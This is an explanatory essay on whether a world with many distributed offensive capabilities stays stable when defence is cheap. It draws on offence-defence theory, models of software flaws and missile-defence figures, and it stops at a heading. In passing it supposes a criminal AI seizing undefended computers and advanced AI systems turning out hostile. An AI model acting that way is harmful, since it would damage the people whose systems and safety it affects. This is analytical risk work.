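# Whether a world with many distributed offensive capabilities is stable when offence can be countered cheaply

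## The claim and its terms

Offensive capability is distributed when many independent actors, whether states, armed groups, criminals or individuals, have the means to do serious harm. Nuclear weapons are only mildly distributed, since just nine states have them, while almost anyone can get small drones or malicious software. A countermeasure is anything that stops an attack, limits its damage or makes it not worth attempting. The claim is that if defenders can counter attacks easily, it matters little how many actors are able to attack.

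Much policy on dangerous technology depends on whether the claim is true. If it is, governments can tolerate wide access and focus on defences. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* supports the claim with an example from biology. It argues that regulating the safety features of benchtop DNA synthesisers, which assemble genetic material to order, is hard, but that a successful pandemic is much harder to create when everyone can get vaccines and treatments. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* takes the opposite view of weapons that a superintelligent AI might invent. It argues that such weapons would be so cheap that every holder would endanger everyone else, no defence would work reliably, and the only remedy would be to keep most actors from ever acquiring them.

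### The exchange on LessWrong

An early, short version of the dispute appears in the comments under Hoffman's post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong, a discussion site used by people concerned about AI risk. Readers were commenting on Hoffman's own copy of the post by 3 April 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, and its founding strategy was to publish its research so that many people would have access to it. Hoffman objected that publication also helps those who care less about safety.

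In the comments, the discussion moved from laboratories to armies. One reader remarked that every country with a computer science department was now a potential belligerent, and another answered that every such country could also try to build defences. In a third comment, a reader argued that AI helps defenders because it is good at prediction and at spotting suspicious circumstances, which is useful to whoever expects an attack but of no immediate use to the attacker. The same commenter added that each attack plausibly has a countermeasure, even if nobody has thought of it yet, compared the situation to the trenches of the First World War, and judged the cost of such defences "little more than an annoyance economically".

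The commenter replied that defence is harder than attack, because a defender has to cover a territory through 360 degrees around and 90 degrees up, while the attacker chooses one direction. In the commenter's view, no state can safely go without military AI if its rivals have it, and the AI systems will favour offensive solutions because defence is harder. States would then, as they customarily do, build offensive forces able to survive a first strike, and the world would end up with "a huge surplus of distributed offensive power". The commenter had little confidence that such a world could avoid a catastrophic conflict.

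Another participant responded to the geometric asymmetry with several more, some favouring offence and others defence. The table lists them all, with the geometric one at the top left.

| Helps the attacker | Helps the defender |
|---|---|
| The attacker picks one direction, and the defender must watch all of them. | The attacker needs long supply lines, and the defender is at home. |
| The attacker can put everything into one surprise, and the defender must be ready constantly. | Every weapon the attacker brings has to move, while the defender can plug weapons into power plants and use mountains as armour. |
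| The defender has to keep things in good repair, and things fall apart by themselves. | The attacker breaks an expectation on which everyone relies (a "Schelling point") and so may bring neutral parties in on the other side. |
| The attacker can hide its strength until the day, and the defender must show enough of it to deter. | The attacker profits only if the target stays useful or is crippled at once, and the defender can commit to purely destructive retaliation. |

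The participant who drew up the list thought the pessimist more likely right than wrong, but had no confidence in that judgement. Counting the entries would not have helped, because how much each one matters depends on the conflict. Nearly all of them come from war between states over land. Someone who breaks into computers needs no supply line, and can often hide well enough that no neutral party knows whom to punish. A terrorist does not mind leaving the target useless. Few of the defender's advantages still apply when the attackers are anonymous individuals instead of armies, but such attackers can still easily use surprise and choose their targets freely.

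The commenter's answer put the claim in its usual form, which is that the outcome depends on whether AI improves attack or defence more. The commenter argued that AI could watch every direction for early signs of attack, and that a surplus of offensive power would be "of little or no consequence" if others could easily counter it. The commenter also counted a retaliatory strike as part of defence, which is a large concession to make in passing. Deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation without being able to block it, works only on an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. As offensive means spread, more of the people who hold them will be impossible to identify or have nothing to lose.

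### Premises and conclusion

Written out, the argument needs more premises than the comment contained:

1. Many actors hold the means to do serious harm.
2. For each of those means a countermeasure exists.
3. The countermeasure is cheap enough for the people at risk to have it.
4. It reaches them before attackers have done much damage.
5. Whatever still gets through does only tolerable harm.

These premises imply that the number of actors able to attack makes little difference to stability. Both sides of the LessWrong exchange accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that many attackers exist, and they disagreed about whether countermeasures do. Nobody there stated the premises about timing and tolerable harm. The timing premise is implicit in the word "equilibrium", which describes the situation after defenders have adapted and leaves out the months or years before that. As for tolerable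 harm, if "easily countered" means that no attack ever succeeds, the claim is true by definition and useless. It is interesting only when applied to real countermeasures, which work most of the time, arrive late and protect some people better than others.

The second premise has had the most discussion since. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, restate the geometric argument as a "many-to-one" problem, in which defence must secure many vulnerabilities but offence needs only one success. They argue that offence has often won historically for this reason. There are two good answers to this argument. For the first, *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* describes the attacker's problem as proving that some vulnerability exists and the defender's as proving that none does. A defender can work on whole categories of attack at once instead of checking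 one point after another, which would look endless. For example, an engineer can make a certain kind of programming error impossible instead of hunting for each instance of it.

The other answer is that an attacker usually has to succeed at more than one thing. Rebecca Slayton argued this about operations between states in an article on the cyber offence-defence balance. She pointed out that launching a cyberattack takes more than finding and exploiting a flaw, and that the rest of the work offsets part of the attacker's advantage. Schneier (2017) endorsed her argument in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*. Suppose an operation has five stages, each of which succeeds half the time. If all five must succeed, the operation succeeds about 3% of the time. Automation that made each stage 90% reliable would raise that to 59%, so the protection lasts only while the stages remain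 difficult.

### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of international relations studied this question long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so states with no wish for war may arm against each other. The severity of this dilemma depends on whether defence or offence has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. Jervis split the question of advantage into two. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow.

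Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann made the idea measurable in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces, so a high value favours the defender. They defined it for particular pairs of states and assumed that both sides use their forces as well as possible, so that a badly led army does not count as evidence about the balance.

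Most of the attackers who matter to the claim want money, disruption or deaths, not territory. The offence-defence balance can be defined more widely, but just as precisely, as the relative ease of attacking and defending for one objective, one kind of conflict and one set of actors. Under this definition, neither "cyber" nor "AI" has a single balance. The same defender may be well placed to stop the theft of a ministry's file but badly placed to stop the shutdown of a power grid, or the reverse.

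For individual weapons, the more convenient measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the cost of stopping one more attack divided by the cost of launching it. A *low* ratio favours the defender. The ratio is harder to apply when there are many attackers, because their budgets add up. At a ratio of 0.5, a defender facing a hundred attackers who each spend $1 million needs $50 million, far more than any one of them spends. Defenders can also pool their resources, and if a countermeasure is a design or a piece of software, one defender can develop it and the others can copy it.

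### Stable in which sense, and cheap for whom

"Stable" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean that the harm in any year stays at a level a society can absorb. It can mean that nobody gains by striking first, which is Jervis's second question. It can also mean that disturbances correct themselves, so that a new method of attack does damage for a while but the damage falls as defenders adapt.

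A world can have one of these without the others. In payment fraud, criminals profit from striking first, but banks can absorb the losses. Two nuclear powers may each have nothing to gain from a first strike because the other's forces would survive it, yet the harm from a single failure could exceed any tolerable limit. This complicates the trench comparison in the LessWrong thread. Defence had the advantage on the Western Front, which prevented conquest and meant the lines barely moved for years. But that advantage did not limit the losses, and the war killed some nine million soldiers. Nor did it deter the war, which began partly because, as Jervis pointed out, leaders in 1914 believed that offence had the advantage.

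"Cheap" is just as loose. A countermeasure may be cheap for each attack it stops, which is what the cost-exchange ratio measures, but expensive in total. For example, an interceptor might cost $1,000 and bring down a $10,000 weapon, a ratio of 0.1. But if the defender cannot tell which of 10,000 sites the attacker will choose, and each needs a $100,000 launcher, the defender must spend $1 billion before the first shot, against an attacker who may own ten weapons. This is the geometric argument expressed in money. The defender needs a large fixed investment, which a rich defender may be able to make.

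Even a countermeasure that is cheap in total may be expensive for whoever has to pay for it. A security update is free to download, but a hospital may have to take its scanners out of service for a night to install it. A cheap countermeasure can go unused for years when the person who would pay for it is not the one the attack would hurt.

### Two measures of harm

The leak-through rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed despite the countermeasures. Call it *p*, call the number of attempts *n* and the harm done by each success *L*. Then

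expected harm = *n* × *p* × *L*

and, if the attempts are independent of one another,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For fraud, expected harm is the right measure. If a bank faces a million fraudulent payments of $200 each and stops 99.9% of them, it loses a thousand payments, or $200,000. At least one attempt is practically certain to succeed, but that doesn't matter to the bank. If attempts double, losses double, and the bank can respond in proportion.

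Ruinous harm is damage so large that a single successful attack is intolerable, so the chance of at least one success is a better measure of the risk than the average damage. With the same leak-through rate of 0.1%, that chance grows with the number of attempts as follows.

| Independent attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
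| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A defence that stops 999 of every 1,000 attacks would be excellent for a bank, but against 1,000 attempts at something ruinous it would probably let at least one through. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender would have to let through only about one attack in 100,000, and to halve that rate each time the number of attempts doubled. Risk also accumulates over time, so a 1% chance of disaster each year amounts to a 63% chance over a century.

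*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) gives the extreme case as a thought experiment about a nuclear weapon simple enough to build at home. A mistake in building it would usually blow up the hemisphere. In the story, the elites send instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise the bomb, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week. This could happen without any attack, because the number of attempts includes accidents, which neither a threat of retaliation nor a better interceptor would stop.

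The difference between the two measures also matters for an argument in the LessWrong thread for having many competing AI projects. One commenter reasoned that if an advanced AI has only some chance of sharing human values, it may be wise to reduce variance by building more such systems. Suppose each system independently has a 10% chance of turning out hostile. With ten systems instead of one, the outcome is more predictable on average, but the chance that at least one is hostile rises from 10% to 65%. Building ten is a good choice if the other nine can contain a hostile system, but a terrible choice if one hostile system is enough to cause ruin.

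Both formulas are simplifications. Attempts are often not independent, because many targets share the same defence. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that this defence has a hidden weakness that lets all 1,000 attacks through. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to 0.1%. That is better where one success would be ruinous, but worse for an insurer, who can cover steady small losses more easily than a rare enormous one.

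The number of attempts can also depend on the leak-through rate. An attacker who wants money will try only if the gain multiplied by that rate exceeds the cost of trying. If a successful attack gains $1,000 and each attempt costs $1, attacks lose money when the rate is below 0.1%, so a cheap countermeasure that achieves this can end them altogether. If automation cuts the cost of an attempt to one cent, the rate must be below 0.001% to have the same effect. This calculation does not apply to an attacker who wants destruction for its own sake. Formal contest models treat more fully how attackers and defenders adjust to each other.

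### Five questions for every case

Whether the claim holds for a given weapon therefore depends on the answers to five questions:

- **Cost.** What does it cost to stop one more attack, compared with launching it, and what does the whole defence cost before any attack comes?
- **Speed.** How long is the response lag, the time between the start of a threat and the working countermeasure reaching those exposed to it?
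- **Coverage.** Whom does the countermeasure leave unprotected? A reader of Hoffman's post imagined a criminal AI that would take over only the computers without a stronger AI to defend them, and added that this meant almost all computers.
- **Harm of one success.** Can the victims absorb the attacks that get through, or would one be ruinous?
- **Who pays.** Does the cost of the countermeasure fall on the people it protects, and can they afford it? Proposals for "defensive acceleration", the deliberate funding of protective technology ahead of dangerous technology, assume that markets alone will often leave this bill unpaid.

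## Two models of what happens as both sides grow stronger

A cost-exchange ratio that holds today may not hold once both sides have doubled their spending. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones illustrated the offence-defence balance with a state that must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million. If that ratio were fixed, an attacker would need $6 million to defeat a defender who had invested $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change with the amounts invested. This matters for technology as much as for budgets, because a tool that makes both sides twice as productive has much the same effect as doubling both budgets.

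Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall. If a defender can afford to wall off only half of a border, the attacker goes round the end and the wall achieves little. A defender with twice the budget can close the border, and gets much more than twice the protection. In 1940 Germany exploited a gap in France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian border. Cost was a significant reason for the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

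### Why equal growth can help the attacker and then the defender

To make this precise, they use a *contest success function*, a tool from economics that gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and *S* is any suitable measure of the attacker's success, such as territory taken or secrets stolen. In two simple models, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the attacker's expected success first rises and then falls as *A* and *D* increase in a fixed ratio. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

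One model describes a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, up to the density at which they start to get in each other's way. The defender has the advantage in local fighting, so the attacker needs a certain multiple of the defender's force at a point to break through there.

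Suppose a front has ten points, at most one unit of troops fits usefully at each point, and the attacker needs a local advantage of 2 to 1. The defender spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole unit against a point where the defender has 0.1, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker strikes at two points and gets 1.2 through. With four units each, only 0.8 gets through. With five, nothing does, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot fit more than one unit at any of them. A much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, gives the same rise and fall.

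### The software-flaw model

The other model applies the idea to zero-days, software flaws that attackers know and the software's makers do not. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker and the defender both search for them, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the defender finds a flaw, it repairs it, and the attacker can no longer use it. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

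E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed the number that exist. The second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Because the two searches are independent, this is also the share of the attacker's finds that the defender has missed.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort. If each finds 10, the defender has probably found only 1 of the attacker's 10, which leaves 9 usable. If each finds 50, 25 of the attacker's remain usable. If each finds 90, only 9 do, and if each finds all 100, none do. The attacker has the most usable flaws when each side has found half of the total.

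The same formula gives the number of flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw, meaning one the defender has missed. That number is about 1.1 when the defender has found 10 of the 100, 2 when it has found 50, 10 when it has found 90, and 100 when it has found 99. The defender's first 50 discoveries therefore raise the number by only 1, while the nine after its 90th raise it by 90.

This helps explain an old disagreement in computer security. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that looking for flaws to repair them does little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, his argument holds only at low levels of effort. Even at those levels, more effort by the defender alone always reduces the number of usable flaws, so the defender gains nothing by holding back. The attacker gains only when its own effort grows as well.

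### Four conditions that together produce the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe then generalise by treating any target as having a set of routes an attacker could use. Each side covers these routes to some degree, up to a maximum. What happens on each route depends on how well each side covers it, and the outcome of the whole attack depends on what happens on all the routes. If four conditions hold, equal growth favours offence first and defence later.

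| Condition | What it requires | How the software model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Local defence superiority | An attack along a fully covered route achieves almost nothing. | A repaired flaw is useless to the attacker. |
| Saturation | With enough investment, the defender fully covers every route. | The number of flaws is finite. |
| Gap exploitation | At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a route that the defender covers much less well. | Two independent searches rarely turn up the same few flaws. |
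| Aggregative success | The whole attack fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on at least one. | The attacker's total is the sum of its usable flaws. |

Under these conditions, there is no attack when neither side invests. At a moderate level of investment, the attacker finds a gap, and one gap is enough to achieve something. At a high level, the defender covers every route, so the attack fails on each of them and therefore as a whole. The attacker's prospects must start to fall somewhere between the moderate and high levels. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that doesn't meet one of them may still follow the pattern.

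Saturation is the condition most likely to fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could launch enough interceptors to cover every path a missile might take, and they call saturation by defensive drone swarms plausible but far from certain. Local defence superiority can fail too. In the model, a flaw stops being dangerous once the defender finds it, but in practice someone still has to write a fix and install it on every machine.

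Saturation also limits the "many-to-one" argument, which holds only until the defender has secured every route of attack. Whether that ever happens depends on how many routes there are and whether new ones keep appearing.

### What the simple version leaves out

The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, so some overlap by chance. This is why, when each side finds ten of the 100 flaws, the attacker is left with nine usable flaws rather than ten. The table compares this case with two extremes, calculated for the same 100 flaws. In one, both sides find the same flaws in the same order. In the other, the attacker searches only where the defender has not.

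| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws if discoveries are independent | If both sides find the same flaws | If they overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human searchers do, which would help defenders. An attacker with the same tool as the defender would then find mostly flaws that the defender also finds, and would have to use them before they were repaired. But an attacker who can guess which tool the defender uses may deliberately search for flaws that it misses. Full coverage defeats the attacker in all three columns, but the results at partial coverage differ greatly.

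The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, whereas real developers add some with every release. Suppose they add ten a month, and defenders find half of all undiscovered flaws each month. The number undiscovered then settles at 20 before each month's search and 10 after it. If defenders find 90% instead, it settles at about 11 before the search and 1 after it. So defenders can come close to saturation but have to keep searching to stay there. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge this when they say that automation would decisively favour defence if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

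Their two remaining simplifications are that discoveries grow in proportion to effort and that the contest has a single round. The pattern still held when they tested diminishing returns to effort. They expected it to hold over several rounds too, but had not explored this in depth. The analysis covers only growth within one kind of contest. New technology can also create a new kind of contest or change the rules of an old one, as machine guns and barbed wire did before 1914, and the old function then no longer applies.

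### Many attackers

The formula has only one attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not extend it to the many attackers of a world with distributed capabilities, but doing so only requires applying their assumption of independence to each attacker separately. Suppose twenty attackers each find 5 of the 100 flaws. The chance that all twenty miss a particular flaw is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so together they find about 64. About 32 of those remain usable if the defender has found 50 flaws, and about 6 if it has found 90.

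| Attackers, each finding 5 of 100 flaws | Flaws known to at least one of them | Usable if the defender has found 50 | Usable if it has found 90 | Usable if it has found 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 64 | 32 | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

Going from one attacker to a hundred multiplies the usable flaws by about twenty, however many flaws the defender has found. That means about 47 more openings if the defender has found half of the 100 flaws, but less than one more if it has found 99. The number of attackers therefore stops mattering only as the defender gets close to finding every flaw. This supports the claim that easily countered capabilities do little harm, but only if "easily" means that the defender can find nearly all the flaws. A defender who has found half of them has done a great deal of work, and the number of attackers still matters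 very much.

How close the defender must come to finding every flaw depends on how much harm an exploit could do. When the defender has found 99 of 100 flaws, the chance that at least one of twenty attackers knows the remaining one is 64%. With a hundred attackers, it is over 99%. For fraud, one remaining flaw is a nuisance. If exploiting it would be ruinous, finding the other 99 gives almost no protection against a hundred attackers.

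More defenders help in the same way, provided they share what they find. Twenty defenders who each find 5 flaws and pool them know 64 of the 100, exactly as many as twenty attackers know between them. The calculation then runs as follows:

| Number on each side | Usable flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 23 |
| 60 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.6 |

These numbers partly support both the pessimist and the optimist in the LessWrong exchange. If the ability to find flaws spreads equally to attackers and defenders, things get worse at first and then better. The improvement depends on defenders sharing what they find, because a defender who keeps a discovery private protects only its own machines, while each attacker can do damage with the few flaws it has found alone.

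### When the race itself creates new weaknesses

Garfinkel and Dafoe left open what happens when the contest runs over time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model such a race. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though they write for themselves, and their monograph is preliminary. Its last chapter describes an attacker that uses AI agents and becomes more capable over time, while a defender builds up a stock of *prevention*. By this they mean lasting changes that remove openings, such as revoking a password or deleting a destructive tool. Two equations govern the race:

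d*a*/d*t* = *a* × (*μ*e^(−*θP*) − *δ*)

d*P*/d*t* = *π* − *ξa*

In the first equation, the attacker's capability *a* grows at a base rate *μ* and decays at the rate *δ*. The stock of prevention *P* slows the growth by leaving less to exploit, and *θ* sets how strongly it does so. In the second equation, the defender adds to *P* at a steady rate *π*, while each unit of the attacker's capability opens new weaknesses at the rate *ξ*. The danger at any moment is proportional to *a*e^(−*θP*), so it rises with the attacker's capability and falls with prevention.

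This race can end in two ways, depending on where it starts. In one, prevention accumulates faster than new weaknesses appear, the attacker's capability starts to shrink, and the danger falls towards zero. In the other, the attacker opens weaknesses faster than the defender can close them, the stock of prevention runs out, and the danger grows without limit. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with *μ* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1, *θ* = 1, *π* = 0.3 and *ξ* = 0.5. Running the equations forward from zero prevention shows that an attacker's capability peaks at about 0.32 and then declines if it starts at 0.1. If it starts at 0.5, the attacker exhausts the defender's prevention almost at once and keeps growing stronger.

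The dynamic model changes the earlier result only under some conditions. If *ξ* is zero, the attacker's growth opens no new weaknesses, and prevention accumulates. The attacker may gain ground for a while, but it eventually declines from any starting point, much as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with its fixed number of flaws. If *ξ* is above zero, growth no longer guarantees a defensive phase, because the defender can lose before reaching it. The outcome then depends on how fast the defender closes weaknesses compared with how fast a more capable attacker opens them.

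Nagaraj and Lee also compare detecting attacks with removing a dangerous capability altogether. Detection has to keep up with the attacker, so its cost grows with the attacker's capability. If that capability grows at the rate *g* and the defender discounts future costs at the rate *r*, the total cost of detection is proportional to 1/(*r* − *g*). At a discount rate of 10% a year, detection costs twice as much against an attacker growing at 5% a year as against one that is not growing, and ten times as much at 9%. Removal costs the same at any growth rate, because even a stronger attacker cannot use an opening that no longer exists.

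The conclusion that prevention beats detection follows partly from the assumptions. Detection does not appear in the equation for irreversible harm, so it could not have reduced that harm. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *ξ* for a real system. The model has only one attacker. It also does not include the defender's skill as a separate quantity that grows, although the monograph's abstract describes two sides whose capabilities develop together. If AI also sped up the defender's work, *π* would rise over time, which would make containment more likely. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting who wins.

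### Why a partial shift towards defence can make things worse

None of these models shows whether the world is better off when defence gains. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, an undated draft by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, argues that the welfare of states is U-shaped. States do best when defence has a large advantage, second best when offence has a large advantage, and worst in between. In the two-state case, a gain for defence therefore helps when offence and defence start out near balance, but can leave states worse off when offence starts out far ahead.

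Two identical states play the same game in every period. They first choose what share of their resources to spend on arms. Each sees the other's choice, and then both decide whether to attack. A state cannot consume what it spends on arms, which are useful only for deterring or winning a war. If neither attacks, they split the disputed issues evenly and the game continues. If there is a war, the winner eliminates the loser, takes its territory and never needs arms again.

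If the attacker has arms *a* and the defender has arms *d*, the attacker's chance of winning is

*ma* / (*ma* + *d*)

where *m* measures the advantage of offence. At *m* = 1 neither side has an advantage, and at *m* = 1/3 an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance. The draft also treats a war as a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate and leads to another. The chance of stalemate is 1/(*m* + 1), which gives the following figures for two equally armed states.

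| Advantage of offence (*m*) | Chance that the attacker wins | Chance that an operation ends in stalemate | Expected number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9% | 91% | 11 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 75% | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 1.1 |

(One formula in the draft turns the expected number of operations upside down, but its derivation and discussion support the version used here.)

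When defence has a large advantage, a war would be long, but a small army is enough to deter one. As offence improves, each state needs more arms to deter the other, so peace becomes more expensive. Eventually no affordable amount of arms will deter an attack, and the states go to war.

Arms races are most intense near the middle because extra arms make the most difference there. At *m* = 1, an attacker that enlarges its army by 10% raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. At *m* = 10, the same increase raises it only from 90.9% to 91.7%, since striking first matters more than having the larger army. States that expect a war therefore spend less on it when offence has a large advantage, and the war ends sooner. Near the middle, states either spend heavily on arms while at peace or fight a large, long war.

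Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Napoleon. In 1806 conditions in Prussia suited a rapid attack, so he invaded with the 160,000 men he had available and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was harder to attack because it was larger and poorer, so he spent months assembling an army of 685,000 for the invasion of 1812. Most of those men died, deserted or were captured. The comparison fits the model but does not test it, because Bressler and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

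The U-shape implies that the effect of building countermeasures depends on the starting point. If offence and defence are evenly matched, any shift towards defence helps. But if offence starts with a large advantage, a countermeasure that cuts an attack's chance of success from near certainty to about half can leave both states worse off, because they now have reason to build much larger forces and a war between them would last longer. They end up better off than they started only if defence improves further, by enough to make peace inexpensive to maintain.

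This probably does not carry over to a world of many attackers. In the model, strong offence leads to comparatively good outcomes because a single war ends the conflict. The winner absorbs the loser, and neither has to arm again. No single war can end the threat from thousands of anonymous criminals, because even if the police eliminate one group, the others remain and new ones form. Without a final settlement, a large advantage for offence means only that attacks keep succeeding, and the case against a partial improvement in defence mostly disappears.

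Conquest did not always bring peace between states either. The draft's main example of a beneficial shift towards offence is Japan, where rulers with siege cannon and permanent armies ended more than a century of civil war and prepared the way for the peaceful Edo period. But in 1592 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified the country, sent his huge idle army to invade Korea, and the war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Bressler and colleagues themselves describe the invasion as a case of a state that found peace too expensive. The invasion also shows that removing one rival does not end the danger when there are others.

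Two further assumptions affect the result. When both peace and war are possible outcomes, the draft assumes the states reach peace, so it leaves out wars that begin only because each side fears the other will strike first. Those are the wars Jervis feared most when offence has the advantage. The draft also keeps the balance between offence and defence fixed, although it notes that armies respond to strong offence by improving their defences and to strong defence by improving their offence, as they did between 1915 and 1918.

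If war is so destructive that even certain victory is worse than peace, neither state attacks, whatever the balance between offence and defence, and the U-shape disappears. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that, because of nuclear weapons, it may now hold for much of the world. They warn that the model leaves out accidents and the dangerous period before a new nuclear state can retaliate reliably. They also note that effective missile defences would weaken the condition, because a state that could block retaliation would have less to lose by attacking.

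## Nuclear missiles and missile defence

Nuclear missiles are the most important example of a large offensive arsenal that nobody has found a cheap way to block. During the Cold War, the two superpowers each fielded over 10,000 strategic warheads, and a single warhead over a large US city could kill a million people. The United States has spent about $400 billion since 1957 on ways to shoot missiles down. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that none of the resulting systems has proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles. The prospect of retaliation has been the main restraint on nuclear-armed states.

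### Why adding to both sides helps the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe take a simple formula for missile attacks from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, and apply it to missiles fired at a warship. The defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles, and the expected number of hits is

E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Here *A* is the number of attacking missiles and *D* is the number of interceptors. *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it is aimed at, and *Q* is the chance that a missile hits its target if it is not intercepted. With *Q* = 1 and *P* = 0.8, the formula gives these results.

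| Missiles | Interceptors | Interceptors per missile | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 300 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 8 |

The leak-through rate, the share of missiles that get past the defence, depends only on the number of interceptors per missile. If the numbers of missiles and interceptors both grow tenfold, the rate stays the same and ten times as many missiles get through. The defender can lower the rate only by increasing its interceptors by a larger factor than the attacker increases its missiles.

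Against nuclear weapons even that is not enough, because the defender needs to limit the number of hits, not just the share of missiles that get through. Suppose it wants the expected number of hits to be at most 0.1. Against 10 missiles it needs three interceptors per missile, or 30 in total. Against 100 missiles it needs five per missile, or 500, and against 1,000 it needs six per missile, or 6,000. A 100-fold increase in missiles therefore requires a 200-fold increase in interceptors.

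In the software model, defenders eventually run out of flaws to repair, but missile defence has no such end point because every new missile is another target to hit. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that filling the sky with interceptors would probably not bring saturation, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another.

The formula also overstates how well the defence works, because it assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they share a design flaw, or all home in on the same decoy, firing more of them doesn't help. For example, if there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes every interceptor miss, a defender facing 100 missiles will suffer at least ten hits on average, however many interceptors it buys.

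### Stopping an ICBM

A defender can try to stop an ICBM in three phases of its flight. The engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Because the last phase is so short, interceptors must be based close to whatever they protect, which makes defending a whole country in this phase impractical.

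Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only system deployed to protect the continental United States, attacks warheads while they coast through space. There is no air there to slow light objects, so a balloon coated in aluminium follows the same path as a warhead and can look the same to radar. The system has 44 interceptors, and its operators would fire four or five at each object they could not rule out as a decoy, so they could engage 8 to 11 objects. Ten missiles, each carrying one warhead and one convincing decoy, would release 20. An attacker could also blind the radars by exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude.

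The American Physical Society limited its assessment to North Korea, the easiest of the relevant opponents to defend against, and considered attacks by one ICBM or by ten. It expects US missile defence capabilities to remain low for the next 15 years. US interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, even though the testers chose favourable conditions and did not include realistic decoys.

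The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disagreed with the same conclusion when it appeared in the first edition, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The agency has some support from the Pentagon's testing office, which says the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The two judgements are compatible if North Korea's countermeasures remain simple. US intelligence judged in 1999 that countries developing long-range missiles would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested the missiles, and North Korea has been flight-testing ICBMs since 2017.

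Defences have done better against missiles with conventional warheads. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed, and Israel and its partners stopped 60% to 80% of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets, two air bases and a radar site, and did little damage. Most observers called the defence a success, but the result would have been catastrophic if even one of those ten warheads had been nuclear and aimed at a city.

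### Nitze's test

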